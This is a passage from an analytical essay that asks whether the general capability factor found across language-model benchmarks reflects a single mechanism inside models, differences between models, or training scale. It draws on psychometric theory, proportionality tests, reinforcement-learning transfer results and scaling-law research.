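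The remaining argument for one mechanism is simplicity. Twelve benchmarks form 66 pairs, and one cause seems a better explanation for 66 positive correlations than 66 coincidences. But scale or a developer's budget could also explain all the correlations as a single cause, and neither is an ability inside the model. A simple explanation also has to fit the data, and a statistical model with only one factor fitted Ilić and Gignac's data badly.

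### What a single cause would have to do

If one quantity inside a model causes all its scores, changing that quantity should change all the scores, by amounts fixed in advance. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has made a related argument about humans, that if intelligence is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals.

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) distinguishes two readings of the one-factor equation, *z*(*j*) = λ(*j*) × *f* + *e*(*j*). On the basic reading, the equation only describes how the scores vary together. On the structural reading, anything that affects the scores does so through *f*. A good fit supports the basic reading, but it is also compatible with a treatment that acts on each test separately.

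The structural reading can be wrong in a way that researchers can detect, even though they cannot observe *f*. Suppose someone alters a model so that *f* changes by an amount Δ*f*, and nothing else changes. The score on test *j* then changes by λ(*j*) × Δ*f*. For two tests, *j* and *k*, the ratio of the changes is

(change in *j*) / (change in *k*) = λ(*j*) / λ(*k*)

The amount Δ*f* cancels out, so nobody needs to know how far the underlying quantity moved.

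If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, an alteration that lowers *f* by one standard deviation should lower their scores by 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. An alteration half as strong should lower them by 0.45 and 0.30, keeping the ratio at 3 to 2.

| Effect on the test with loading 0.9 | Effect on the test with loading 0.6 | Could *f* alone be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.60 | Yes |
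| −0.45 | −0.30 | Yes |
| −0.60 | −0.60 | No, the effects should differ |
| −0.90 | 0 | No, both should fall |
| +0.30 | −0.20 | No, both should move the same way |

These are standardized units, based on how much scores vary across models. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points on the first test and 10 on the second, a one-unit fall in *f* lowers the first score by 18 points and the second by 6. The ratio in raw points is therefore 3 to 1, and anyone who expected it to be 3 to 2 would reject the view by mistake.

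Comparing the sizes of the drops is a much stronger test than looking for correlations. Suppose a researcher adds noise to a model's weights in equal steps, and each step lowers the first test score by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. The two scores correlate perfectly across the altered versions. But if *f* were the only cause, the drops should match the ratio of the tests' loadings, so a drop of 0.1 on the first test should come with a drop of only about 0.07 on the second. In the contingent world, a positive correlation would be no surprise, because noise could easily damage two unrelated mechanisms at once, but there would be no particular reason for the drops to match that ratio. With 12 tests, a single alteration gives 11 independent ratios, any of which could differ from what the loadings predict.

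One objection is that the loadings come from differences between models and may not apply inside a particular one. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt have a second test that avoids this problem because it doesn't use the loadings. It requires at least three conditions, such as the original model and two different alterations. If there is only one cause, both alterations must change the scores in the same proportions, though one can have larger effects. For example, a new prompt might lower scores on two tests by 0.6 and 0.4, and noise might lower them by 0.3 and 0.2. If noise instead lowered them by 0.1 and 0.4, no single cause could explain both results, whatever its loadings.

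VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried both tests on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular questionnaire with five statements that appear to measure one thing. The rule also applies to outcomes, so they used deaths over the following four years. On four of the statements, the people who agreed most were 15 to 28 percent less likely to die than those who agreed least. On the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2 percent. If satisfaction were a single cause, chance would produce a mismatch this large about once in 90 billion times. The test without loadings rejected a single cause just as clearly. They still consider the scale useful. They note that passing such tests would not prove a single cause, though passing many would be evidence for one.

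### Human gains and the loadings

The best-known human case is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ of about three points per decade during the 20th century. In *To g or Not to g*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11 subtests taken by 1,187 children between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to the subtests' loadings, since nonverbal scores rose more than the loadings implied and verbal scores rose less. Earlier studies had disagreed on this. Many had compared different children at a single age, whereas these researchers followed the same children for years.

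The evidence from deliberate training is more mixed. *We Can Boost IQ* revisits an experiment that used 28 tests to measure the effects of training. Reasoning and acquired knowledge improved about equally, as might be expected if they had a common cause, but scores rose more on some reasoning tests than on others.

Changes in scores over time also correlate less strongly with one another than scores from a single testing do. In one of the studies in *Beyond Structure and Change*, the general factor explained 66.7 and 59.3 percent of the variance in scores at two testings a year apart, while the main dimension of change explained 41 percent of the variance in changes. In another, the figures were 58.4 and 51.9 percent for scores and 22.4 percent for changes. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the gap, since a change includes the errors of both testings.

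### Training one model on one subject

The closest evidence for language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models trained this way with the versions they started from on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell 3.19 points in the others. In the most extreme case they describe, a small coding model gained 30.12 points in its own subject and lost 23.31 elsewhere.

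Those 18 models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model on 40,000 problems each. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on coding, and one on reasoning that depends on knowledge, as in law or medicine. Training on mathematics helped with coding, and training on coding helped with mathematics, but neither helped with the knowledge-based tasks. Training on knowledge-based reasoning helped somewhat with mathematics and coding.

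Other experiments also found limits to how much training in one subject improves performance in others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics benchmarks, but it barely helped with coding or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but they improved at logic, simulation and table tasks mainly when trained on each one directly.

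The training method also matters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Both methods used only mathematics. Outside mathematics, fine-tuning sharply improved a few skills and pushed others below their starting level, while reinforcement learning affected skills much more evenly. If a single quantity were responsible, the two methods should have produced the same pattern across skills.

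These results count heavily against the literal deep world, where developers can only raise everything at once. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which models have a general capacity as well as many specific skills. Its defenders can reasonably say that mathematics practice mostly adds mathematical skill, so it is a poor way to change the general capacity. They would still need to explain why other scores fell. Perhaps the training overwrote some specific skills. But if defenders can attribute every mismatch to specific skills, no result could count against their view. A fairer test would alter models in ways that aren't aimed at any subject and check whether the effects follow the loadings.

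Most of the models in these experiments were also small, and all the experiments date from 2025. Burnham points to signs of wider transfer in newer models. They have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never practiced, and they write software almost as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones.

Any test based on ratios also has a measurement problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that benchmark scores show only which model is better, not by how much. Going from 50 to 60 percent may take a smaller improvement than going from 85 to 95, and a score of 98 percent can hardly rise at all. Stretching one part of the scale would change a ratio of 3 to 2, so small departures from the predicted ratio are weak evidence.

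The direction of a change is more reliable than its size, because no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can turn a fall into a rise. Two of the 18 models that Hu and colleagues tested had statistically significant gains in their own subjects and significant losses in others, which is evidence against a single cause on any scale. Large differences in effect size would also be informative, because the loadings in current sets of benchmarks are so similar. In the data from Haznitrama and colleagues, a single cause should affect the benchmark with the highest loading only about 1.2 times as much as the one with the lowest.

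## The view that the factor describes only differences between models

The general factor could explain why some models score higher than others without causing anything that happens inside any one of them. Psychometricians have defended this reading of human intelligence for more than 20 years. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give its best-known statement in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They argue that a factor analysis of many people's test scores cannot support a claim about a cause at work inside one person, however well the one-factor equation fits. Their example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with *E* = *mc*² without his extraordinary intelligence, which most people would take to describe such a cause.

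### A real variable that works between individuals

People who hold this view still think the factor is real. Researchers who estimate that John is more intelligent than Jane accept that they could be wrong, which is possible only if there is a true answer. If a latent variable were only a weighted sum of scores, each new set of tests would define a different one, so nobody could say that two tests measure the same thing.

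A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, and Borsboom (2006) points out that it can no more cause those scores than a total can cause the items it adds up. The AI studies that report only a first principal component have not yet proposed a possible cause, either inside models or between them.

If the latent variable is real, it could be a cause in two senses. Differences in people's positions on it could cause differences in their scores, or one person's position could cause that person's answers. Borsboom and colleagues accept the first claim and reject the second. They argue that "a constant cannot be a cause", because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and each person has a single fixed position in the statistical model.

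One objection to this view is that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. Its proponents argue that we make sense of this claim by imagining someone like John, or in the extreme case a fruit fly, taking the test in Einstein's place. This comparison between individuals contains no information about how Einstein's own mind worked.

Height, by contrast, can vary within one person in the same way it varies between people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Intelligence might work like this too, but somebody would have to show it.

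Borsboom and colleagues also imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. They argue that intelligence is not one of these steps. This is the least convincing part of their case, because processor speed is not a step in a computer program either, yet it affects how long every step takes.

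### Three ways a factor can relate to individuals

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three cases. The human examples below are theirs, and the last column applies the same definitions to language models.

| Case | Structure within individuals | Human example | Equivalent in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally homogeneous | The same in everyone, and the same as between individuals | Arousal, if people vary from hour to hour along the dimension on which they differ from others | Altering any model moves its scores together, in the pattern found across models |
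| Locally heterogeneous | Different in different individuals | Psychological distress, if it has one dimension in some people and several in others | Altering one model moves all its scores together, while in another mathematics and factual recall move separately |
| Locally irrelevant | None, because each individual's position never changes | A perfectly stable personality trait | A model with frozen weights, where retesting yields only chance variation |

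Researchers can learn about processes inside individuals from the differences between them only in the first case. Borsboom and colleagues expected that case to be rare, and called it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists could not say which case applied to intelligence. The COGITO study later found that daily scores follow different patterns in different people, which points to the second case, at least for short-term changes.

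In the third case, they call the latent variable an emergent property, meaning a characteristic of the population that its members lack. Income inequality, for example, is a property of a country and not of any one citizen. It still depends entirely on what individual citizens earn, just as a factor that describes differences between people depends on the mental processes that produce their answers.

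A factor model can fit well across individuals in all three cases. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation by Peter Molenaar and others in which each artificial person's scores varied over time according to a different structure, with up to four factors. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between these people. In another simulation, people's positions on the between-person factor correlated only weakly, and in some cases negatively, with the positions computed from their own data over time.

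Such mismatches arise partly because individuals can reach the same level in different ways. A chess rating puts all players on one scale, but two players with equal ratings may rely on different strengths, such as knowledge of standard positions or creativity. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which the activity of amateurs and experts differed in kind. Higher-rated players tended to show less activity in the medial temporal lobes and nearby areas (a correlation of −0.84), while experts showed more activity in the frontal regions associated with retrieving memories. The way people play may therefore change as they improve, even though the rating rises smoothly from beginner to grandmaster.

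### Shared parts and sources of difference

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that *g* is a mechanism that evolved to solve unfamiliar problems, such as how to cross a flooded river. Borsboom and Dolan call this a category mistake in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006). Every healthy person has a heart, which a doctor could discover by examining one body, whereas *g* is a variable on which each person has a position, like a runner's rank in a race. They quote Jensen, who wrote that *g* "could never have been discovered with N = 1", that is, by studying one person.

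A part that every individual has can contribute nothing to the differences between individuals. Suppose four models all have the same reasoning component, which adds 50 points to their scores in both mathematics and law. Each also has a separate skill for each subject, worth either 10 or 20 points, and the four models cover the four possible combinations. Their scores in mathematics and law are 60 and 60, 60 and 70, 70 and 60, and 70 and 70. The correlation between the subjects is zero, so there is no general factor, but disabling the reasoning component would lower every model's scores by 50 points in both subjects.

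Suppose three other models each have separate skills for mathematics and law, with no shared component. More careful developers build both skills better, so the models' mathematics and law scores are 50 and 50, 60 and 60, and 70 and 70. The correlation is +1, although disabling the mathematics skill in any of these models would leave its law score unchanged. Differences in the developers' care, which is not part of any model, cause the correlation.

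Borsboom and Dolan use birth weight to make the second point about people. Differences in birth weight may cause differences in health, athletic ability and the chance of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, researchers might still infer a latent variable from the correlations among these outcomes. They would have found a common cause, but they would be wrong to look for a corresponding organ.

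The positive correlations between mental abilities may not have a single source. In the mutualism theory of intelligence, abilities such as memory and language skill help one another develop in childhood, and this produces the correlations. According to *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), *g* would then be "an index variable without a causal role", and looking for it in the brain or the genes would be useless.

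The factor could still come from a part inside each model. If a reasoning component worked better in some models than in others, it would raise or lower all of a model's scores together.

Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues think general intelligence in humans is unlikely to have a single underlying part, and compare it to the "racing ability" of cars, bicycles and horse carriages. Vehicles that are faster on one track will usually be faster on others, and a Ferrari really has more racing ability than a carriage. But a researcher who tried to locate racing ability would find an engine for the car, a cyclist's legs for the bicycle and a horse for the carriage.

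The vehicle analogy is probably weaker for language models. Nearly all of them are transformers trained on similar text, so they may be more like a group of gasoline cars. Engine power would explain much of the difference in those cars' racing ability, and it is a property of a part that every car has. How well the analogy applies to AI therefore depends on how similar the models are inside, which researchers have to find out by examining their internals.

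### Must a cause in a population be a cause in someone?

Weinberger's *If Intelligence Is a Cause, It Is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015) argues against the idea that a variable could be a cause only between individuals. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) summarizes the argument and replies to it. Weinberger uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which causal claims are claims about what would happen if someone intervened on the cause. In this theory, a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one part of that population. Weinberger extends this to individuals: if differences in *g* cause differences in test scores, then for at least one person, changing that person's intelligence would change their scores as the one-factor equation predicts. Only the locally homogeneous case would then allow a causal reading.

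Borsboom replies that an intervention can change John's position on the factor without touching John. A factor score only locates a person relative to a population. On the usual standardized scale, a score of 1 means that John stands above 84 percent of people if the scores follow a bell curve. If the population's average rises to µ and its standard deviation becomes σ, John's new score is

(1 − µ)/σ

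With µ = 1 and σ = 1, his score falls from 1 to 0. Making John less intelligent could have the same result, and the two interventions are indistinguishable in the statistical model. Smoking is not relative in this way, since whether John smokes has nothing to do with how many other people do.

Borsboom gives the example of Vincenzo Nibali, who won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If someone else had been faster, Nibali would have finished second and not won the jersey, even if he had ridden in exactly the same way.

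The same thing happens on AI leaderboards whenever a stronger model comes out. Suppose five models have average scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent, and take these averages as a rough measure of the factor. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so the model with 70 percent has a standardized score of +0.71. Then three new models join, each with 90 percent. The mean rises to 71.25 and the standard deviation to about 18.3, so the same model's standardized score drops to −0.07, although its weights and answers have not changed.

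Such a shift can look like a change inside the model. If the average position on the factor rises and the spread stays the same, an unaltered model's standardized scores fall in proportion to the tests' loadings, which is the pattern the proportionality test is used to detect. Anyone running that test on an altered model therefore has to compare the model with a fixed set of other models.

Borsboom's reply is logically valid, but as he acknowledges, it requires the test scores to be relative too. The model in the example still answers 70 percent of the questions correctly after the other models improve. People who ask what makes a model capable usually want to explain those correct answers, and changes among other models cannot explain them.

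Borsboom concedes most of this. He says that he does not find the purely between-individuals reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and that it cannot support what psychologists do with *g*. Searching for "genes for intelligence", for example, hardly makes sense if intelligence only describes how people compare. He claims only that the statistical model does not require the within-person reading. Likewise, the claim that a new training method raises a model's general ability is about a change in that model, so it needs evidence beyond a leaderboard.

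Lee (2012) takes a middle position. He denies that a common factor causes the scores used to compute it, but allows that it could cause or be caused by other high-level things. On this view, a model's general capability might help explain how many companies adopt it without explaining how it answers any particular question.

### Matching the question to the level

Much of this dispute arises because researchers ask about one level and collect data at another. Lundh separates research on populations, on persons and on the mechanisms inside persons, following a division in genetics. Population geneticists study how common genes are in a group, classical geneticists study how an individual inherits them, and molecular geneticists study the processes inside cells. For language models, the corresponding levels would be many models' scores on a leaderboard, one model's behavior under different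 conditions, and the circuits inside its network.

Lundh describes John Richters's review of 39 studies in leading psychology journals. The typical study began with a question about individual people's characteristics, switched without comment to statistics about the whole sample, and then discussed the results as if they applied to individuals. AI researchers can easily do the same if they ask what a model can do, compute a factor across a hundred models, and conclude that "the model" has a general ability.

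A factor that exists only at the population level can still be useful to science. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander ask whether latent variables are scientific kinds, meaning categories that a science has good reason to prefer over others. By one standard, a category qualifies if it supports successful predictions. *g* does well by that standard, since intelligence at age 11 accounts for roughly 20 to 60 percent of the variance in school results at 16, depending on the subject. By another standard, a psychological category must also correspond to something within each person it applies to, and *g* has not met that standard.

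Godman and Bellander see this as a dilemma for psychology. Researchers could give up categories such as *g* and start again by following individuals over time. But that approach has produced few findings that generalize, and scores that rise and fall together within a person may reflect the season or the time of day. Or they could keep the categories that predict well and accept that these do not describe individual minds.

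AI researchers have less need to choose, because they use the factor for different purposes. A company estimating how a new model will do on an untested task needs only a good prediction, which the factor provides. But a safety researcher who wants to remove a dangerous ability without damaging the others needs to know what the abilities share inside that model.

### Models can be altered

In humans, the view that the factor describes only differences between individuals is hard to refute, partly because nobody can easily change a person's intelligence. Borsboom calls Weinberger optimistic for supposing that someone could manipulate whatever a person's intelligence consists of. Protzko (2016) argues that cognitive training can at least test theories about the structure of intelligence, but training programs mostly target one component, such as processing speed or working memory. Researchers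 also have no untrained copy of the same person for comparison.

Language models remove these obstacles, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy it, change one copy and test both. Researchers can therefore look for a cause inside a single model instead of only comparing models. This is the strongest objection to treating the factor as a fact about the population only.

The platform-shoes comparison suggests one way to do so. Suppose models that average 60 percent usually score about 60 in both mathematics and law. A researcher takes a model that scores 80 in both and damages it until its average is also 60. If the factor is locally homogeneous, the damaged model should resemble the naturally weaker ones and score about 60 in both subjects. If the damaged model instead scores 40 in mathematics and 80 in law, its scores have changed in a different pattern from the one seen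 across models.

Researchers can also use retesting without alteration to answer a question that psychologists considered unanswerable. Suppose that people of equal intelligence have a 70 percent chance of answering an item correctly. Each of them might succeed 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of them might always succeed and the rest always fail. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same person the same item many times and erase the person's memory after each attempt. A language model that starts each conversation afresh meets this condition. If models with equal factor scores were split between those that always get a question right and those that always get it wrong, the 70 percent would describe the group but no individual model.

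Comparing a model with a damaged copy of itself shows what the damage did to that model, which a leaderboard cannot show. Two models on a leaderboard usually differ in size, training data, developer and release date all at once, whereas the damaged copy differs from the original only in what the researcher changed and what followed from that change. Defenders of the between-individuals reading could reply that the copy is a new model, so the comparison is still between models. They would have a point if the damage were so severe that the copy could no longer reasonably be considered the same model.

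A more practical limit is that developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private, so outside researchers can vary the prompt and a few settings but cannot damage or retrain the network. If models are locally heterogeneous, results from open-weight models may not apply to the closed ones.

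## The view that scale produces the factor without a unified mechanism

In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have bigger feet and have had more years to listen and read. Among children who are all exactly seven, the correlation should mostly disappear.

Language models may be like these children, with scale in place of age. Developers who spend more on training get larger models trained on more text, and these models tend to be better at arithmetic, law and programming. Scores in these subjects would then correlate across models even if nothing inside a model connected the abilities. Developers would not have to work on each ability separately, as they do in Epoch AI's contingent world, because training a bigger model on more of the same text would improve them all.

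### A general factor from compute alone

Researchers usually measure scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. This is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They normally work with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase counts as one step.

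Suppose that model *i*'s score on test *j* is

*s*(*i*,*j*) = *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) × *c*(*i*) + *e*(*i*,*j*)

where *c*(*i*) is the model's log compute, *a*(*j*) is a constant, *b*(*j*) is the number of points gained per tenfold increase, and *e*(*i*,*j*) is noise. The noise has nothing to do with compute or with the noise on other tests. Only compute can then make scores on two tests vary together, and their covariance is

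covariance(*j*,*k*) = *b*(*j*) × *b*(*k*) × variance of *c*

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two tests turns this into a correlation. If ρ(*j*) is the correlation between test *j* and log compute, the result is

*r*(*j*,*k*) = ρ(*j*) × ρ(*k*)

This is exactly the one-factor pattern, with log compute as the factor and each test's correlation with it as the loading.

If five tests each correlate 0.9 with log compute and are otherwise unrelated, every pair correlates 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24, so the first component explains 84.8 percent of the variance. That is more than the 79.4 percent Zhu (2026) found in real models, even though the calculation includes no general ability.

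Factor analysis cannot show whether a common factor is an ability inside each model or the money spent on training it. Suppose three tests have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 across models. The square of the first test's loading is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9, and the other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.6. These loadings could be the tests' correlations with either the ability or the spending. Testing more models would only make the estimates of the loadings more precise.

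*Beyond the factor indeterminacy problem using genome-wide association data* describes the same difficulty in behavioral science, where many causal explanations can account for one set of correlations. Researchers there have started to use genetic data as outside information. Outside information is easier to get for language models because many developers of open models publish parameter counts and the amount of training text.

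The derivation also implies that the size of the factor depends on which models are in the table. Suppose each test gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.84 points. If log compute has a standard deviation of 1, the tests correlate at 0.81, as above. If it has a standard deviation of 0.25, they correlate at 0.21 and the first component's share drops to 37 percent, though each model works the same way as before. Real tables usually cover a wide range of compute. According to Kearns, the compute used to train language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017.

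### How closely the factor follows model size

Kearns makes the most direct case that the general factor is really scale, using scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. The largest factor explained 72 percent of the common variance, and parameter count accounted for about 47 percent of the variance in that factor. The earlier studies found similar or weaker relationships. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with log parameters, which therefore accounted for about 49 percent of its variance. The corresponding share for Ilić and Gignac's general factor was 25 percent.

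These figures are too low for the number of parameters to be the whole explanation. In the five-test example, log compute would account for about 96 percent of the differences in the models' average scores.

The product rule gives another check on whether size alone explains the correlations. Across the 19 tasks, model size predicted scores with an R² of at most 0.52, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.72. If size were the only common cause, no two tasks could correlate above 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52, yet the average pair correlated at 0.64. The comparison is approximate because Kearns fitted S-shaped curves to size and used rank correlations between tasks, but something other than the number of parameters must also contribute to the correlations.

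Kearns's second argument is that adding size to the statistical model replaced the dominant factor with three smaller ones, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". But this statistical model also transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise with size. The transformation alone, with no information about size, gave factors of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the split can't be due to including size. Kearns also says that the analysis cannot establish causes.

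A defender of the scale view can fairly reply that parameter count is a poor measure of scale. One 7-billion-parameter model may have trained on ten times as much text as another, and many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of other developers' models. A better test would account for the amount of training data and compare models trained in similar ways.

### Observational scaling laws

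Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made this comparison, although they were mainly interested in forecasting. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on it. Fitting one normally requires training a series of models at different sizes, which most researchers can't afford. Ruan and colleagues instead used public models from 21 families (sets of related models, such as Llama 2, that come in several sizes). They included only base models, which have not had instruction tuning.

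They summarized each model's benchmark scores with a few principal components and proposed that each component *S* depends on compute *C* as

*S* = θ(*f*) × log *C* + ν(*f*)

where θ(*f*) and ν(*f*) are the slope and starting level for family *f*. Within families whose models shared a training recipe, log compute accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the first component. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into higher scores. The approach forecast well, too. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks where it acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

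The close fit within families is weak evidence about how many abilities a model has, although it appears to support the scale view strongly. Ruan and colleagues kept three components, which they describe as general capability, reasoning and programming. Together these explain about 97 percent of the variance. Suppose reasoning and programming are unconnected, and that in one family each tenfold increase in compute raises reasoning by 2 units and programming by 1. Four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, could then score (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). The two abilities correlate perfectly, so a single general factor accounts for all the variation in this family even though the abilities are separate. The second dimension appears only when this family is compared with another that gains, for example, 1 unit of reasoning and 2 of programming from the same increase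 in compute.

Differences in efficiency also weaken the law as an explanation, because Ruan and colleagues estimate θ(*f*) and ν(*f*) from the same scores that the law describes. Anything that makes a whole family better counts as efficiency, whether it is cleaner training text or a stronger general ability. To claim that "effective scale" causes the general factor, researchers would have to measure efficiency without using those scores.

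Most later work allows scale to affect different skills differently. *Sloth* (2024) predicts several latent skills from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and derives rules for how best to scale up each skill. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the interaction between parameters and training text. The latent skills in its model correspond roughly to mathematics, following instructions, common sense, and logical or linguistic reasoning.

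*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of compute, after any further training. This score follows an S-shaped curve in log compute. On new data, the curve's calibration error was 2.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a baseline that ignored compute. If compute limits the score a model can reach, that could help explain why size correlates only moderately with leaderboard scores, since a large model can still do badly if its developers train it poorly.

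### Many separate skills, learned in order

The scale view also needs an explanation of why extra training would improve unconnected abilities at the same time. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn a huge number of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. "Quantization" in the title refers to these skills, which they call "quanta", and not to storing a network's numbers at lower precision, which is the usual meaning in machine learning.

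The hypothesis is that some skills help with predicting text more often than others, and networks learn the most often useful ones first. A network with a larger training budget learns more skills in the same order. How often the *k*-th skill helps is proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. With α = 0.4, the second skill helps 38 percent as often as the first, and the tenth only 4 percent as often.

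A network's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. The part of the loss that further learning could remove comes from skills the network lacks, and is roughly proportional to *n*^−α after it has learned *n* skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills. If learning each skill takes a fixed number of examples, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power 1/(α+1). With α = 0.4, ten times as much text gives only about 5.2 times as many skills.

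Michaud and colleagues were trying to explain why loss falls smoothly, but a fixed learning order would also produce a general factor. Suppose a mathematics benchmark depends only on the odd-numbered skills and a law benchmark only on the even-numbered ones. Networks that have learned the first 100, 200 and 300 skills then have 50, 100 and 150 skills for each subject. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate perfectly across these networks, even though the benchmarks share no skills.

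Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received a string of zeros and ones and had to work out whether the three positions assigned to that subtask contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and they learned each one fairly suddenly. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these sudden improvements.

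The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, as the hypothesis predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They interpret this to mean that predicting most tokens requires several skills, but they concede that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

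They also tried to find the skills inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the direction in which training on a token would push the model's parameters. Many of the groups made sense; one, for example, involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the hypothesis predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the hypothesis but is not much evidence for it.

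Researchers still use the hypothesis. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) revises it, suggesting that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original hypothesis predicts the benefit of more parameters well but usually underestimates the benefit of more training steps.

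The most important criticism for the general factor is about the assumption that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored, and that methods for finding skills often produce ones people can't interpret. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which language models learned the components of a task before the task that combines them. If algebra depends on arithmetic, anything that damages arithmetic will also damage algebra. If thousands of skills relied on a few basic ones, those few would amount to a partly shared mechanism, even though the network had learned each skill separately.

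### Scale has to act through the weights

The obvious reply to the scale view is that scale can be the external cause of the correlations and still raise scores through a unified ability inside the model. A finished model answers questions using only its weights, so compute can affect its answers only by changing those weights during training.

Age works the same way in children. Their foot size correlates with both their hand size and their vocabulary because all three increase with age. But feet and hands grow through the same bodily process, while children learn words by listening and reading. A child who lacks growth hormone will usually have small feet and hands but can have a normal vocabulary. So knowing that age is the common cause isn't enough to work out which abilities or body parts share a process.

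Holding scale fixed doesn't fully settle whether the factor reflects a unified mechanism. If compute completely determined a model's general ability, models with equal compute would have equal ability, and the correlations between tests would vanish even though the ability was real. If some correlation remained, it could come from another external cause, such as the quality of the training text.

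The remaining dispute is whether more compute raises a single quantity inside the model that improves every score, or improves separate mechanisms for mathematics, law and recall, each of which raises its own scores. Both versions produce the same correlations across models if the quantity or mechanisms involved closely follow compute.

Twin researchers test for a single channel much as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do, by checking whether different causes affect the scores in the same proportions. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* compares the influences of genes, surroundings that twins share, and surroundings they don't. Franic (2014) reports that matching patterns seem to be "the exception rather than the rule" in human data. For example, in Rijsdijk and colleagues' analysis of a standard adult intelligence test, the genetic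 influences had several layers of factors, like the scores themselves, while the influences of unshared surroundings formed a single factor.

For language models, parameters and training text can play the roles of genes and environment. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. If scale acts through a single quantity, and every score rises with that quantity, then the split that maximizes it must be best for every test. If different tests have different best splits, scale must act through more than one quantity. Uneven score scales don't affect this comparison, because stretching a scale can't change which split scores highest.

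Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) that the best use of compute depends on the skill. Answering knowledge questions and writing code scaled differently, even after the researchers corrected for how much of each kind of material was in the training text. Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a sample of text they have set aside. A poorly chosen mix of skills in that sample could change the estimated best number of parameters by nearly 50 percent.

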